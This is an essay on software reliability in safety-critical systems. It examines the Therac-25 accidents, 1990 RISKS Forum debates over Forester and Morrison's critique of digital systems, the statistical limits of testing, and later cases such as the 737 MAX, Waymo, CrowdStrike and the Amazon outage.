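The second Yakima accident had a different cause. While the operator prepared the patient, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, and the beam came on at full energy while the turntable held only the mirror that staff used to position patients. AECL corrected the fault by making the program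 store a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one.

Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, had caused the first three accidents. They thought software had probably caused the Hamilton accident, although AECL had blamed a faulty switch.

### Interlocks and risk figures

AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are safety devices that stop a machine from operating in a dangerous condition. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years with little documentation, reusing parts of the older machines' programs.

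The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry fault as the Therac-25 at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the problem to the unusual ways the students edited the settings. The protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance.

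AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 shows how little the company worried about its software. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained from the analysis. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10^-11 without explaining how they had arrived at it. After the Hamilton accident, AECL never managed to reproduce the switch failure it suspected, but it modified the switches and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

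When the first Yakima patient developed a striped burn, the hospital's staff discounted an overdose partly because of the large improvement AECL had claimed with this second figure. They considered whether her heating pad had caused the burn and X-rayed it, but the pattern of its wires did not match.

In a later analysis, AECL gave all software failures the same rate, one in 10,000 per hour. Leveson and Turner compared this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. They were more favourable to AECL's decision to add hardware interlocks for two functions whose code the inspectors could not confidently declare reliable.

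### AECL's slow response

After the first accident, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied that it could not. In November 1985 the Canadian authorities asked for changes, including a complete shutdown after certain dose errors. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three. It also failed to install the independent check on the turntable's position that a consultant had recommended in September. According to the physicist at the hospital in Tyler, AECL staff said in March 1986 that they knew of no earlier overdoses, although the company had recalled machines after the Hamilton accident.

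After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals in a letter to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then produced a plan for permanent repairs in June 1986 and issued its fifth and final revision in July 1987. Its quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose nine months later. The American and Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use only after that overdose, advice that stood until August 1987.

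Poor reporting made the delay worse. Manufacturers had to report injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not. Leveson and Turner cited a US government audit office finding that the FDA knew of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. This underreporting weakens Raymond Turney's inference that computers added little to the danger of medical treatment, which he based on the small number of reports in the RISKS Forum.

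### Was it a sudden digital failure?

Forester and Morrison wrote three years before the investigation appeared, and its findings support part of their use of the case. In the second Yakima accident, one wrong value in a single byte turned an ordinary treatment into a massive overdose. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, so two years of successful use had not revealed the fault. Edward Miller of the FDA doubted that testing would find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

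The case fits their claim about *total* failure less well. The program kept running after the overdoses, and operators could continue by pressing a key. There were also warnings before the accidents. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine could produce about 40 dose-rate malfunctions in a day, and AECL had received complaints of possible overdoses for months before the deaths at Tyler. The Therac-20 is the strongest evidence against blaming digital machines alone, because a digital fault that killed people on the Therac-25 blew fuses on the Therac-20.

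Leveson and Turner therefore argued that AECL could not make the machine safe by correcting individual errors. "There is always another software bug," they wrote. They blamed poor software engineering and a design that depended on software for safety, and recommended that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. They called two more radical responses, building perfect software and keeping software out of such systems, "overly pessimistic". Forester and Morrison's recommendation is close to the second.

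### Leveson's view in 2017

Similar radiation overdoses continued after the Therac-25. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found many of the same mistakes in other industries, where engineers still replaced hardware safeguards with software and assumed that reused programs were safe. In 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports on them, she had always found an earlier risk assessment that decision makers had used to rule out the accident.

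As an alternative, Leveson pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, whose managers accept only evidence that others can verify and do not allow predictions of probability. The navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and none of the submarines in it had sunk since. However, this record does not show how much of the improvement came from excluding probabilities and how much from the programme's other measures.

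Leveson also observed that almost all software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, such as a dangerous situation the designers had overlooked, rather than from coding errors. The known Therac-25 faults are exceptions. Forester and Morrison's theory of discrete states explains little about accidents caused by flawed requirements, because an analogue controller built to the same requirements could be just as dangerous. Their objection to formal proof is more useful, because it concerned flawed specifications.

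## Where the critics disagreed, and what later evidence shows

In August 1990 the RISKS Forum carried a short summary of Forester and Morrison's article from the magazine *World Press Review*. It reported 22 fatal Black Hawk helicopter crashes. Two issues later, Morrison wrote in to say that 22 people had died in 5 crashes. On 31 August Pete Mellor posted the synopsis of the full article and a separate critique in the RISKS Digest, and other readers argued over both until at least 8 September. Mellor agreed with much of the article, including its claim that design faults had become one of the most important causes of failure in complex systems. He and the other readers disagreed with Forester and Morrison mainly about how to explain such failures, how to measure reliability and what to do about the danger.

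### The Black Hawk crashes

The correct figures match those in an investigation by Knight-Ridder newspapers that a reader had posted in the RISKS Digest of 9 November 1987. In five accidents since 1982, Black Hawks flying below 1,000 feet had suddenly dived into the ground, killing everyone aboard. Senior army investigators believed that radio waves had entered the helicopters' wiring and produced false commands. The US Army listed mechanical causes for three of the crashes and had not found the cause of the other two.

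Major Phil Soucy, a Pentagon spokesman, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ordinary Radio Waves Allegedly Can Knock Down Combat Copter* that the Army could not link a single death or incident to radio interference. He told UPI in March 1988 that, at worst, interference in tests had moved the stabilator, the helicopter's movable rear wing, by four or five degrees, which a trained crew could easily correct.

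However, the Army had warned pilots in August 1987 that flying near microwave antennas or ship radar could change the Black Hawk's attitude without a command from them. The Navy had heavily shielded its own version. Howard Etkind, a safety engineer on the Black Hawk programme in the late 1980s, recalled in the RISKS Digest (1995) that helicopters had received uncommanded inputs near very powerful radio towers. In the cases he knew of, the helicopters had usually hit the ground nose low with the stabilator fully down.

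Interference could therefore move the controls, but nobody had publicly proved that it caused a crash. Forester and Morrison treated interference as the established cause of the crashes, and Mellor accepted this. Even if they were right, the crashes are a poor example of the dangers of digital machines, because radio waves can also upset analogue circuits and the Navy's remedy was shielding rather than better software.

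### Is digital worse than analogue?

Mellor complained that Forester and Morrison used "catastrophic" without making clear whether they meant a sudden, unpredictable failure or one with appalling consequences. He called the sudden kind a "wild failure". A wild failure can be harmless, as when a computer game freezes, while brakes that wear out gradually can kill.

Mellor accepted that digital systems have many more discontinuities than analogue ones, but other readers doubted that analogue systems were much safer. Martin Ewing of Yale University pointed out in the RISKS Digest of 7 September 1990 that one failed component can change an analogue circuit's output as drastically as a digital fault. He thought the safest controls were passive, as in a nuclear reactor that becomes less reactive as it heats up. Peter da Silva mentioned the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which the wind shook apart in 1940.

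Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto disputed a claim that engineers would never attempt systems as complex as modern digital ones with analogue technology alone. In the RISKS Digest of 8 September 1990, he cited Concorde's analogue engine computers, in which adjusting one setting affected others. He also believed that four US battleships still aimed their guns with mechanical computers from the Second World War. The Avro Arrow, a Canadian fighter, had flown at twice the speed of sound in 1958 with analogue fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals rather than mechanical linkages carry the pilot's commands. These examples show that analogue and mechanical systems can be complex too, but they are weaker evidence about sudden failure, because Spencer did not describe how any of the systems failed.

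Nancy Leveson, later co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, doubted that it made sense to ask which type of system is more reliable in general. Engineers can use either type to perform the same function in a simple or elaborate way. She described a Rube Goldberg cartoon of a pencil sharpener that depends on a kite, moths, an opossum and a woodpecker. It can fail in many ways, but it comes with an emergency knife, so its owner may be more likely to end up with a sharp pencil than someone whose ordinary sharpener breaks.

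For critical systems, Leveson preferred parts with known failure modes and failure rates to parts that might fail less often but at rates she could not determine. Analogue and mechanical parts often had this advantage because engineers had reused and improved the designs over long periods. Wear was also easier to detect than a design error. Engineers tended to add extra functions to digital parts because doing so seemed cheap, and every addition was another opportunity for a mistake.

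This is a better reason for caution than Forester and Morrison's claim that digital machines are inherently unreliable. It explains why a well-understood digital part may be safer than a new analogue one, and why the safer choice could change as engineers gain experience.

Forester and Morrison still had a point about sudden failure. Maner's *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996) describes a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 as a 16-bit number that could not exceed 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system collapsed, so the staff had to work manually for a long period. By contrast, when a mechanical odometer runs out of digits, it returns to zero and the car's brakes still work.

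The brakes keep working because nothing connects them to the odometer. Designers can separate the parts of a digital system too, but they have to do so deliberately. Martin Minow, another reader, thought isolation was an advantage of putting part of a system into an analogue circuit, but added that all-digital components could be isolated in the same way.

In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) also considered computers different from all other artefacts, but reached a more hopeful conclusion than Forester and Morrison. They described computers as automatic formal systems, which is why mathematical methods can help to make them safe.

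### Does untestable mean unreliable?

Forester and Morrison tried to calculate how many states a tester would have to check. Their example of 100 on-off signals gives 2^100 combinations, or about 1.27 × 10^30. They assumed 10^4 possible paths through the program and multiplied the two numbers to get about 1.27 × 10^34 internal states.

Mellor rejected the calculation, arguing that the figure of 10^4 was arbitrary and that multiplying inputs by paths is not valid, because different inputs often send a program down the same path. But the state also depends on how far along the path the program has got, so the true number might be even larger. Forester and Morrison had never defined "internal state". Mellor still agreed that exhaustive testing was impossible.

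He disagreed that this made testing useless. A tester can estimate how often a program fails by running a realistic sample of inputs, just as a pollster estimates a country's opinion without asking everyone. The precision of the estimate depends on the size and quality of the sample, and hardly at all on whether the program has a million possible states or 10^34.

The main limit on testing is the reliability required. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who sees no failures can be 99 percent confident that the rate is no higher than λ only once this probability falls to 1 percent, which takes ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ, hours.

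| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one machine | Time on 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 per hour | About 46,000 hours | About 5 years | About 19 days |
| 10^-9 per hour | About 4.6 billion hours | About 525,000 years | About 5,250 years |

The lower target is practical for many products. The higher target, known as ultra-reliability, is the standard for critical aircraft systems. A fleet of 6,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 256 years to accumulate 4.6 billion hours. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that test conditions match real use, testers notice every failure and nobody changes the program.

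Mellor concluded that current methods could not deliver ultra-reliable software and that nobody could measure such reliability, because any failure rate large enough to show up in tests would already be too large. Two papers in 1993 strengthened this part of Forester and Morrison's case. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid the long tests by running several independently written versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers working separately can make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and reported in 1986 that they had found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Confirming that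 two versions are independent enough would require about as much testing as the engineers hoped to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and engineers have no other evidence, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Better evidence about the design can improve these odds, but they found no combination of methods that could justify claiming a failure rate like 10^-9 per hour. Their earlier Scientific American article, *The Risks of Software* (1992), suggested limiting the computer's role in systems whose safety depends on software.

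Software that cannot be tested to the 10^-9 standard may still meet it. Forester and Morrison were right that testing cannot provide the assurance that the most critical uses demand, but they went too far in treating this as evidence of frequent failure. Mellor also saw no logic in their claim that measuring reliability statistically confirmed programming as a "black art". He thought programming could become an engineering discipline through measurement, although he conceded that designers could not use it to predict which methods would work.

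The readers also disagreed about repairs. Robert L. Smith, a programmer, argued that a truly fixed bug stays fixed, so software maintained by its original writers gradually approaches perfection. He was describing ideal maintenance, while others described how old bugs return at ordinary companies. Andrew Koenig had seen companies ship the wrong version of a corrected program, and Michael Tanner of George Mason University had seen programmers delete earlier corrections they did not understand.

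### Should computers be kept out of life-critical work?

Mellor thought modest reliability was enough for many applications and doubted that Forester and Morrison were justified in excluding computers wherever life was at stake. David Gillespie replied in the RISKS Digest of 1 September 1990 that the danger came from the complexity of the task. He argued that air traffic control would still be complicated if people did it with relays or field glasses. He believed computers had taken over parts of it because people were even less reliable at handling so many aircraft.

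Gillespie gave no accident figures, but he identified a gap in Forester and Morrison's argument. Showing that computers fail is not enough to justify removing them, because whatever replaces them will fail too.

It was also unclear which systems the recommendation covered. In the same issue, Leveson recalled an official who had argued that American air traffic control software was not safety-critical because it only gave information to controllers, and a controller or pilot might notice an error in time. She objected that by this reasoning no system is safety-critical, because serious accidents nearly always need several things to go wrong. She would count a system as safety-critical if it could contribute to a hazard, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Forester and Morrison's recommendation would cover almost nothing under the official's definition, but a great deal of ordinary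 equipment under Leveson's.

Clifford Johnson judged whether a computer system was dangerous by the decisions that depended on it. He thought early warning of a missile attack was plainly useful and became dangerous only when commanders had to decide at once whether to retaliate.

Another item in the forum showed the value of a backup. Between July and August 1989, the instrument displays on three British Airways turboprops failed 11 times because of software faults. In three incidents all four went blank, and the crews flew on standby instruments until they could restore the displays. The aviation authority required pilots to stay in their seats below 5,000 feet but allowed the aircraft to keep flying.

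Aircraft makers did not follow Forester and Morrison's advice. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, had digital fly-by-wire controls, and most new large airliners since then have had them too. In its *Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Airbus reports a lower rate of fatal accidents for fly-by-wire airliners than for the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in the comparison, and the software does not account for all of the difference, because newer aircraft have other safety improvements. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that computers were too unreliable for flight control.

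Sudden digital failures happen on these aircraft. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people. In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to false readings from one data unit and a flaw in how the flight control computers handled them. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is an excellent record, but 28 million hours is only about 0.6 percent of the 4.6 billion failure-free hours in the calculation above.

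In a similar incident on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data used by the flight controls, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed modification. Most only had to return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that an update had made them more vulnerable. The incident resembles Forester and Morrison's description of one incorrect state causing sudden erratic behaviour. But the JetBlue flight landed safely, and airlines had modified nearly the whole fleet within days.

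The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are stronger evidence for caution. A program on these aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending false readings. The program did what its designers had specified, so the crashes were not wild failures of the kind Forester and Morrison described. Boeing had broken the rule Leveson gave in 1990, that no single failure should be able to cause unacceptable consequences.

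Driverless cars allow a more direct comparison with people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but the difference is large. There is much less evidence about deaths, because at the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

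Waymo's cars also have trouble with unusual situations. California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Carscoops (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix. But if the injury figures are roughly right, replacing the computers with human drivers would still lead to more injuries.

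On this evidence, Mellor's doubt was justified. Keeping computers out of every life-critical job would have prevented some deaths and probably caused others. Leveson's narrower rule is easier to defend because it would have ruled out the 737 MAX design without grounding the A320.

### Which failures count?

Mellor also objected that Forester and Morrison mixed design faults with sabotage, fires and broken wires. He agreed that anyone studying the social effects of failure had to consider all of these, but thought mixing them obscured the argument about unreliable computers. He would have sorted the incidents by application, cause, effect and cost.

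Walter Maner, a philosopher of computing, objected instead that a "litany" of horror stories was a poor foundation for computer ethics. He accepted that reports by Neumann, Forester and Morrison, and others left little doubt that computers had been involved in real catastrophes. But he thought most of the cases were rare and extreme, and many were unintended, so they gave students little guidance on how to behave. His criticism was about teaching and does not affect the argument about testing, which he accepted.

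Rarity is a weaker objection when the subject is society's dependence on computers, since one rare failure can affect millions of people. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them. Tully and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

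CrowdStrike (2024) explained the fault in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*. The update used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it read past the end of its list and crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had accepted any value for that input, so the program had never needed to look for it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand.

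The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, which took banks, apps and government websites offline, also began with a design fault. According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), several copies of a program kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as part of a routine clean-up, leaving the service with no addresses. This was a race condition, like the fault in the Therac-25 at Tyler. Staff restored the addresses within about three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database took until the following afternoon to recover fully.

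Mellor's distinction matters much more to the engineers who have to prevent such outages than to a hospital that has lost its computers. The hospital needs some other way to treat its patients whether the cause is a bug, a saboteur or a fire. Forester and Morrison were therefore right to include every kind of failure when they wrote about social vulnerability, but the cases of sabotage and fire did not support their claim that computers were unreliable.

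Like the Bank of New York's securities system, CrowdStrike's product and Amazon's database would have fallen outside their recommendation, because they were general-purpose services. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to customers in stages so that it could stop a faulty one before it reached everybody.
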